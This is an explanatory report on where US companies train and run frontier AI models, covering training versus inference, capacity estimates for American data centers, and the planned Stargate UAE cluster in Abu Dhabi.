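# Where US companies train and run frontier AI models: data centers at home and abroad

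## Training, inference and model weights

American AI companies build and run their models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that can draw as much electricity as a city. Most of this computing capacity is in the United States. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the American share of the world's advanced AI computing clusters at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. Since then, OpenAI and cloud companies such as Microsoft have announced large sites abroad, including in Britain, Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates, and Narvik in northern Norway. They often present these sites as "sovereign" AI, meaning AI capacity controlled by the host country. The companies usually disclose how many chips a site will hold and how many megawatts it will draw, but they seldom say what the chips will be used for.

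Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A leading model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, needs both training and inference. The two place different demands on a data center, but a growing amount of work has features of each.

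### Pretraining

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, much of it text. The weights start as random numbers. The model receives a passage, cut into word fragments called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The software works backwards through the model to find the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

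A single chip would need many lifetimes for this, so developers run many copies of the model side by side. One step goes as follows:

1. Each copy takes a different share of the data and computes its own gradient.
2. The copies exchange their gradients over the network and average them.
3. Each copy applies the same average to its weights, so that all the copies remain identical.

In the standard method, no copy can start the next step until the average arrives, so one slow chip or cable delays every copy. Each copy is also too large for one chip and is split across many. These chips exchange intermediate results many times within a step, so they need even faster links.

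This lockstep makes electricity demand swing. The power draw of training chips can jump or fall by 30 to 60 percent within milliseconds as they move between calculating and synchronizing, according to McKinsey's December 2025 article *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*.

Splitting a training run between distant sites can make it much slower. For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Two sites joined by a link of 100 gigabits per second would need 160 seconds to swap gradients once. Over an illustrative 100,000 steps, the swapping alone would take 185 days, while many whole training runs last little more than 100. Pretraining therefore favors a single campus, or neighboring ones with far faster links. Developers have shown that they can synchronize data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, according to *Scaling Intelligence*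 (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the model according to how well it did. Each attempt is called a rollout.

Suppose the task is to repair a faulty computer program. The model makes eight separate attempts, or rollouts, in which it reads files, edits them and tries the result. Each attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. A scoring program then tests each repair and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. In one common method, the software computes a gradient that makes the tokens of the passing attempts more probable and those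 of the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. It then updates the weights and sends the new version to the machines that produce rollouts, and the cycle repeats. When all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks and many rollouts.

Chips do the same work to produce a rollout as to answer a customer. The weights stay fixed while the model generates tokens, and each copy of the model runs independently, with no gradients to exchange. A 50,000-token rollout is a few hundred kilobytes of text, which any internet connection can carry back to the machines that update the weights. Sending out the new weights involves far more data, but developers can reduce this traffic by letting the rollout machines work for a while with a slightly outdated version. A data center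 thousands of miles from the main cluster could therefore help train a frontier model without computing any gradients.

Besides generating rollouts, developers run models to write synthetic data, which is text used to train later models. Epoch AI counts this as research and development. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) classifies workloads by purpose, and groups "inference for research" with training as part of developing frontier models. An engineer who classified workloads by what the chips do would group it with serving customers. So a company can accurately describe a foreign site as an inference site without saying whether it helps to develop the next model.

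### Why inference needs the weights on site

A model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips run the text so far through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights in each one. They therefore need very fast access to the weights, and in practice hold them in attached memory.

Developers keep the size of their leading models secret, so this example assumes a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a common precision for running a model, the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link of 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second can transfer them in 80 seconds. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which some households have, takes about two and a quarter hours.

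Moving a finished model to Abu Dhabi or Narvik is therefore easy, but running it there while the weights stay in Texas would be too slow. If the chips had to fetch the weights over the same link for every token, the model would produce one token every 80 seconds, while users expect dozens per second. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which would reduce the traffic, but they use different weights for different tokens, so the chips still need the full set stored locally.

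A company therefore cannot run inference abroad while keeping all of a model's weights in the United States. If it forwards users' questions to the United States and sends back the answers, the inference happens in the United States. If it splits the model's layers between sites on each side of the ocean, data must cross the ocean for every token, and the foreign site still holds part of the weights. Encryption and access controls can make the foreign copy hard to steal, but the weights are still stored abroad. Brookings lists model weights among the assets in an advanced AI data center, along with chips, proprietary software and training data.

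A company can serve a released model from data centers abroad while keeping its unreleased models, training data and training code at home. A site that trains a frontier model would normally hold all three.

The terabyte example also shows that inference is easy to split across locations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of computing capacity, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen H100s could hold the trillion weights, and sixteen, or two standard servers, would leave room for users' conversations. A company can place one such group or several thousand in a country, and each will answer questions independently of the others.

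### How companies divide their computing

Analysts disagree about how AI computing is split between training and inference. Brookings compares estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA), McKinsey, and EPRI with Epoch AI. If nearly all AI computing were inference, a new foreign site would probably be for inference too, regardless of what its owner said.

AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", according to the IEA's 2026 report on energy and AI. The agency attributes the change to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, and to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Ordinary chat is unlikely to have caused it. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under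 1 percent of what data centers consume. Video, reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query.

McKinsey estimates that training accounts for slightly more data center demand worldwide than inference in 2025, at 23.1 gigawatts against 20.9. It expects inference to lead by 2030, with 93.3 gigawatts against 62.2. Brookings dates the crossover to 2027. McKinsey's article does not state that date explicitly, but it fits the growth rates of 22 percent a year for training and 35 percent for inference, which would make the two about equal in 2026. McKinsey also says that more efficient chips and smaller models, together with slow permits and crowded grids, could limit the growth of inference to between 4 and 7 percent a year. At 7 percent, inference would reach only about 29 gigawatts in 2030, less than half of the forecast for training, although slow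 permits and crowded grids would presumably hold back training too.

EPRI and Epoch AI do not predict whether training or inference will use more power. In August 2025 Epoch AI wrote that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, and that the future split was unclear. The two organizations' white paper relies partly on a theoretical argument by the researcher Erdil, who reasoned in 2024 that spending on training makes each answer better or cheaper, and that wide use of the answers makes further training worth paying for. On this argument, neither kind of spending should greatly exceed the other. EPRI grants that this does not prove an even split. It adds that if the growth of training runs slowed while usage kept rising, inference's share would grow.

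The figures behind the debate are few, and they measure different things.

| Whose computing | Unit | Training | Research | Inference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, three years to about 2022 | Share of energy | 40% | no separate figure | 60% | EPRI |
| Facebook, 2022 paper | Share of power capacity | 20% | 10% | 70% | EPRI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | EPRI |
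| World, 2025 | Gigawatts | 23.1 | no separate figure | 20.9 | McKinsey |
| World, 2030 forecast | Gigawatts | 62.2 | no separate figure | 93.3 | McKinsey |

The Google and Facebook figures date from before the boom in large language models, and Facebook's inference at the time may have had little to do with them. Frontier developers account for only part of the world totals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, out of a total equal to around 20 million H100s. Much of the rest belongs to companies that never train a frontier model, so the industry as a whole can use more computing for inference than for training even when a frontier lab does the opposite.

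Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and cites press reports that it spent $1.8 billion on inference. By those figures, nearly three-quarters of this spending went into developing models. Only about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The estimate covers one company in one year, and ChatGPT has far more users now, so the share spent on inference may well have risen since.

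The word "training" can mislead because analysts often use it for the final run alone, leaving out experiments. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run took less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Many experiments are much smaller than a final run and can be done in a modest data center, so a foreign site too small to pretrain a frontier model could still do much of the work of developing one.

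### Three grades of evidence

Even an exact company-wide split between training and inference would not show what a data center in Abu Dhabi or Narvik is used for. The evidence for individual sites varies in reliability and falls into three grades.

The best evidence is what the company itself has stated in an announcement, contract or filing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing as one of three things for the public to track, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Statements about individual sites tend to be vaguer. A company that promises capacity "for training and inference" could use the site for either or both, and its plans can change before the chips arrive.

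What is known about OpenAI's spending in 2024 comes from The Information and The New York Times. Such press reports usually rely on unnamed people or leaked documents. EPRI uses a projection of $2 billion for inference, while Epoch AI uses one of $1.8 billion. The $1 billion for research is a cost that OpenAI spread over several years, so it does not show how much research computing the company used in 2024.

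The weakest grade of evidence of a site's use, and a very common one, is its size or design. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call a data center of 100 megawatts "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". This agrees with EPRI, which put the largest training runs at 100 to 150 megawatts in mid-2025 and expected 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028. Size is better for ruling out a use than for establishing one. A 100-megawatt site cannot pretrain a leading model by itself, but it can produce rollouts or run experiments. A gigawatt site could pretrain one, or it could run only independent copies of a finished model. At sixteen chips per copy, 100,000 H100s would hold 6,250 copies of the trillion-weight model.

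A data center's design also does little to show whether it is for training or inference. McKinsey gives 100 to 200 kilowatts or more per rack for training and 30 to 150 for inference. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks draw about 130 kilowatts, which fits both ranges. OpenAI's planned cluster in the United Arab Emirates is the only entry outside the United States in EPRI's table of the largest AI data centers. It is listed at 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts to come first. EPRI included it for its size and cautions that a single data center can do several kinds of work.

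## The American sites where frontier models are trained

The largest AI data centers in operation are in the United States, and OpenAI has said it trained a frontier model at one of them, in Abilene, Texas. The best public figures on these sites come from Epoch AI, which tracks 99 large AI data centers worldwide. The table gives its estimates as of November 30, 2026, except for Pryor (November 27) and Wisconsin (July). IT power is the electricity available to a site's computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. H100-equivalents are the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak speed of the chips on site.

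| Campus | Main chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Mostly Nvidia | 676 | 770,000 | Meta |
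| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Nvidia B200 | 636 | 769,000 | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google TPUs | Under 473 | 637,000 | Google |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Nvidia B200 | 369 | 446,000 | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |

The estimate for Colossus 2 is very new. On November 27 Epoch AI still listed the site at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which put it behind New Carlisle in power.

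### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

A data center turns almost all of its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the procedure. Analysts locate a site through news reports, permits and company statements, then count the cooling units in satellite images. They calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

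The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used their model to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. Calculating from the water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

If the number of chips is public, the analysts can start from that number, which is more reliable. At Abilene, each of the eight buildings has about 103 megawatts for about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and networking. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, the low-precision arithmetic that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. A Blackwell chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵, so it counts as 2.5 H100s. Each building therefore has the equivalent of about 127,000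 H100s, and the whole campus just over a million. Where companies disclose neither the number nor the type of chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside. In Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

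Opening dates are uncertain too. In April 2026, a post by Oracle, the cloud company that owns Abilene's chips, implied that only 200 megawatts were running there, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Epoch AI then moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and the current total is based on the assumption that the other two have followed.

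Satellite images also cannot show who uses the chips. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, and the terms for each site are often secret. The public therefore has to rely on owners and users to say what the campuses do.

### The campuses and their models

Abilene has the clearest record of training a frontier model. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) stated in April 2026 that the company had trained GPT-5.5, then its best model, on Nvidia GB200 systems at the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that only two buildings were running by then, with about 206 megawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to about 255,000 H100s. A site a quarter of Abilene's present size was therefore enough to train a leading model in early 2026.

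In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company said the model came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips at "its Stargate site in Texas", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The site is almost certainly Abilene, because OpenAI's two other Stargate sites in Texas, both under construction, had no power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.

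A hundred thousand Blackwell chips would fill two of Abilene's eight buildings. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 online next. All eight buildings hold about that many, although the article does not tie the plans to Abilene. OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 gigawatts, but Epoch AI reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI had moved the extra capacity to other locations and that Microsoft had taken over a 900-megawatt site next door.

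New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt. The head of Amazon's cloud division said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of them were running there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts those as 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 each. The campus has since grown from seven buildings to 18 and probably holds well over a million chips. Epoch AI expects another 14 buildings by March 2028, for a total of 1,925 megawatts.

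New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centers in three states that serve Anthropic. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across the project. Taken literally, "running" Claude means inference, so the report does not establish that Anthropic trained a model in Indiana. The size of the campus does not establish this either.

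Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, formerly called xAI. SpaceX's IPO filing lists 110,000 GB200 chips at the site, followed by 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* equates these 440,000 chips to 1,112,000 of the older H100s and projects the equivalent of 1,824,000 H100s in early 2027, when a third building should be ready.

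According to a 2025 announcement quoted in Epoch AI's older database of chip clusters, the first 550,000 chips planned for Colossus 2 were intended for training. The site has since gained two other users, Anthropic (from June 2026) and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. With three companies sharing the site, none is likely to have all of it for a single training run.

Microsoft owns the two Fairwater sites. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes them as built to train new AI models but also able to serve customers around the world. Microsoft names OpenAI as one of the users. The Wall Street Journal also listed xAI and the French developer Mistral as customers, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* rate it only as likely that the sites provide training capacity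 for OpenAI. The Wisconsin campus is the smallest in the table, but it is planned to reach 2,263 megawatts and 4.5 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, the largest planned size of any site Epoch AI tracks.

Google spreads its capacity over many medium-sized campuses. In June 2026 it had 13 working sites in the United States with a total of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The largest, at Pryor, had 310,000 and has since doubled. Several of the others are close together. Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln in Nebraska and Council Bluffs in Iowa are within about 60 miles of one another and had 510,000 in total. Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster in Ohio had slightly more. If Google links the sites in each group, either group could work as one large campus. Google is also due to get a much bigger site at Goodnight, Texas, which Epoch AI projects will have 2 million H100-equivalents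 by October 2027.

### The largest run a site can do

A site's capacity sets a ceiling on the size of a training run:

Largest run = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They spend the rest of the time waiting for data, exchanging results or recovering from faults. Abilene's peak is 2.02 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. At 30 percent utilization:

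2.02 × 10²¹ × 0.3 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations

Counting only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed, the result falls to about 3.5 × 10²⁷. At 40 percent utilization, the full campus would reach 6.3 × 10²⁷.

Actual training runs can be much smaller than the ceiling. A run on 100,000 Blackwell chips, roughly the number OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations over the same 90 days. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that an operator can also divide a data center among many jobs and users.

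Epoch AI found in June that the record computing capacity for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The latest figures fit that rate. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large site, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2 has almost 15 times as many 27 months later. At that rate, a site that equals the record when it opens and then stops growing will have a quarter of the record capacity 14 months later. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is slower because newer chips do more work per watt. Every record holder in this period has been in the United States.

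Training runs may still outgrow single sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) estimated that, if trends held, the largest run in two years could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any campus has today.

### Training across several sites

Microsoft designed the Fairwater sites to train models together. They are roughly 700 miles apart, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft put the second site so far from the first because of the land and power available there. It connects them with a dedicated fiber-optic network, which uses 120,000 miles of fiber and will eventually include other sites under construction around the country. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training the newest models takes more than one or two data centers.

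Distance adds little delay, since light in a fiber covers 700 miles in about 6 milliseconds. The volume of data is the harder problem. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, two sites needed 160 seconds to swap gradients over a link of 100 gigabits per second. To do it in one second, they would need 16 terabits per second, or 160 such links. That is far beyond an ordinary connection but feasible over a dedicated cable with many fibers. A company that owns both sites and the cable between them can therefore keep chips in different US states synchronized.

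Microsoft explained the network's purpose in its November 2025 announcement but did not name a model that the two sites had trained together. They could not have shared a large run at that point, because the first Wisconsin building did not open until April 2026, according to Epoch AI. The two sites now have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents combined, more than Abilene.

Russinovich also said that nobody had yet needed to train across regions. Google and OpenAI had already trained across data centers, though perhaps not ones so far apart. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on chips in multiple data centers, according to its 2023 technical report, which doesn't give the distances between them. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), analysts who track data centers, call Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-4.5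 in February 2025 that it had pretrained the model across several data centers.

All of this relies on very fast links. Some researchers are trying to make slow links sufficient by having the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then average their changes to the weights, and each continues from the result. If the two sites in the example swapped data every 500 steps, a run of 100,000 steps would need 200 swaps. At 160 seconds each, the swaps would take about nine hours in total, compared with 185 days if the sites swapped data at every step.

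The copies drift apart between swaps, which can make the final model worse. Douillard and colleagues found that training this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as fully synchronized training, but their largest model had only 400 million weights. In November 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so INTELLECT-1's trillion tokens required about 6 × 10²² operations. The 90-day run at Abilene would require nearly 80,000 times as many. These experiments show that training between continents is possible, but not that it works for frontier models. Developers may have taken such methods further without publishing the results.

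### The American share of world AI computing

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, and Epoch AI put China second, with 15 percent. The European Union has less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who also estimate that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

The dataset behind these national shares, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Epoch AI's newer survey of data centers covers about 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, but it concentrates on the United States and so cannot simply replace the older dataset. A fuller count might change the American share, but the lead is large enough that it would probably remain.

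In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle. At the time, Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle's capacity at about 686,000 H100-equivalents, so the known European total would have been less than Abilene alone has today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. In China, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

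Companies sometimes use chips located in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that customers can reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services. If the reported Fairwater customer list is right, Mistral, a leading European AI developer, is using some of the American capacity.

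## Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi

Among the large sites that American AI companies have announced abroad, Stargate UAE is the strongest candidate for training a frontier model. At its planned size of 1 gigawatt, it would draw more power than OpenAI's campus in Abilene does now. But OpenAI and its partners have described only inference work for the site, and as of September 2026 OpenAI had reportedly not signed a lease. OpenAI already serves some customers from chips in the United Arab Emirates, though those chips are probably in other buildings.

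### The plan of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, was to build the campus and run it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, G42 and five partners said that 1 gigawatt of the campus would be Stargate UAE. Stargate is OpenAI's program for building data centers, and this was its first site outside the United States.

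According to the partners' joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply GB300 systems, the successors to the systems OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5, and Cisco would provide networking and security. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, joined without a stated task. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. G42 gave the construction work to its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). When that article appeared in October 2025, G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, which would be late 2028.

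The partners did not say who would own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI would be keeping its weights on machines owned by a company that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed controls. He is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). G42 could not rent the chips to whomever it liked, because the Commerce Department said the campus's computing was reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

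The UAE also promised to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure, including Stargate, for every dollar it spent on the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). This investment could help pay for the American campuses where OpenAI trains its models. A source told Axios that the spending could reach $8 billion to $10 billion in each region. That amount would cover little more than the first stage in Abu Dhabi, since Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion and that of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion.

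### What the partners said the site was for

The joint release names one kind of work for the cluster, "low latency inferencing". Latency is the delay before a user gets a reply, and it depends partly on distance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the site could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius and reach up to half the world's population. The Commerce Department gave the same radius and wrote that American hyperscalers could offer "latency-friendly services" from the campus. Closeness to customers is a reason to build for inference but not for training, because users don't wait for replies from a training run.

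The population figure looks too high. The circle includes most of India, Pakistan and the Middle East, but it leaves out China, Southeast Asia, western Europe and most of Africa, so it probably holds closer to a third of the world's people than half.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the platform would let every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE connect its data to the world's most advanced AI models. This would also be inference, because the models would already exist, though they might be adjusted for each customer. OpenAI said the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and listed government, energy, healthcare, education and transportation as sectors that would use its tools.

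In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, which draws partly on reporting by The National. Xiao said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. In its announcement, G42 named no overseas customers and gave no revenue forecast. Exporting AI services here means selling a model's output to foreigners, which again requires inference.

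Ordinary chat in the UAE alone would be unlikely to use a full gigawatt of computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the finished cluster to have about 2 million H100-equivalents. At sixteen H100s per copy, as in the earlier example, that is enough to run 126,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. This is about one copy for every 90 of the country's 11 million residents, and each copy can serve many people at once. To keep the chips busy, OpenAI would need heavy use by agents, customers in other countries, or work of its own, which could include generating rollouts and synthetic data for its next models.

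Some of OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover training, but it does not show that OpenAI would train its next model in Abu Dhabi. The company described Stargate as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which refers to the amount of hardware and to the program as a whole. It also said that its partnerships would help governments build "sovereign AI capability", which a government might take to include training its own models.

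OpenAI, G42 and the US government do not appear to have publicly promised frontier training at the site or ruled it out. The lack of a promise is weak evidence that the site is meant for inference, because the partners were promoting the project to the UAE in grand terms, and training the world's best models in Abu Dhabi would have been an obvious selling point. OpenAI could still decide to train there, unless the US government has attached unpublished conditions that prevent it.

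The public statements on security do not deal with weights specifically. The Commerce Department said that the UAE would take stringent measures to prevent diversion, in which chips or access to them reach someone the United States has not approved. The two governments would also tighten checks on customers' identities. Cisco's contribution is "zero-trust" security, a design in which every user and device must prove its identity instead of being trusted for already being inside the network. This would make it harder for an intruder to copy weights over the network. By itself, it would give much less protection against someone with physical access to the servers, a risk more specific to sites where a foreign company owns the building and perhaps the chips. OpenAI said only that it wanted allies to have access to AI "responsibly and securely".

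### Large enough to train a frontier model

Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to power about 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 253,000 H100s. That would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI could use nearly all of the chips for about three months.

The table compares the two sites, using the earlier formula for the largest possible run with 90 days and 30 percent utilization.

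| Site and stage | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, about when OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 | 206 | 255,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Stargate UAE, first stage, projected for December 2026 | 200 | 253,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Stargate UAE, full cluster, projected for January 2028 | 1,000 | 2,021,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁷ |

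The largest American sites will be well ahead of Stargate UAE when it reaches each stage. Colossus 2 already has nearly six times the planned capacity of the first stage. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will pass 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times what the full UAE cluster would have. At 1 gigawatt, the finished cluster would be at the bottom of EPRI's range for the largest training runs by 2028. OpenAI could train a very good model there, but it would have larger sites in the United States for its best one.

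Epoch AI had little evidence for its dates. Its latest satellite image of the site is from November 16, 2025, and shows two partly built data centers with no clear sign of others. To estimate when those two would open, Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late and due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected all three to be ready by December.

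The date for the full gigawatt is even less certain. It depends on eight more buildings of 100 megawatts each. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, work on all eight started in December 2025 and finishes by the third quarter of 2027, though Epoch AI had not seen work begin on any of them. Its median estimate, which allows for staggered starts, is January 2028, about nine months earlier than the date G42 gave in October 2025.

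The supply of chips could also hold the project back. Epoch AI cites reported export agreements under which G42 or Oracle could buy 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. One year's allowance would fill the first stage. At that rate, supplying the remaining 1.77 million H100-equivalents with the same kind of chip would take another seven years. But Epoch AI's projection implies better chips, since it has about 75 percent more computing per megawatt in the later buildings than in the first two. The US government has since relaxed its export licensing for G42.

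### The redesign and the unsigned lease

The war that began in February 2026 changed the plan. Iranian attacks in March damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the supposed site. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

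On September 11, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the whole 5-gigawatt project, citing six people familiar with it. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect costs and timing. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

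It is unclear how much of this applies to OpenAI's cluster. Two people told Reuters that the first phase would go ahead with some added protection and that the rest would probably be spread over several locations. Elsewhere in the article, "first phase" means the whole gigawatt of Stargate UAE. If they meant that, OpenAI's cluster would stay in one place and only the other 4 gigawatts would be spread out. If they meant only the first 200 megawatts, the cluster itself would be split up.

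Splitting the campus into several data centers would make training harder but not impossible. The UAE is less than 350 miles across, half the distance between Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, so dedicated fiber could in principle keep the data centers synchronized. The fiber would be an added expense for a builder already paying for air defenses. Inference would not need that network, and a strike on one data center would leave the others working.

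Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to be on hold, according to a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. The agency wrote in its headline that OpenAI has suspended its plans, but the passage it quotes from the newspaper describes only an apparent pause.

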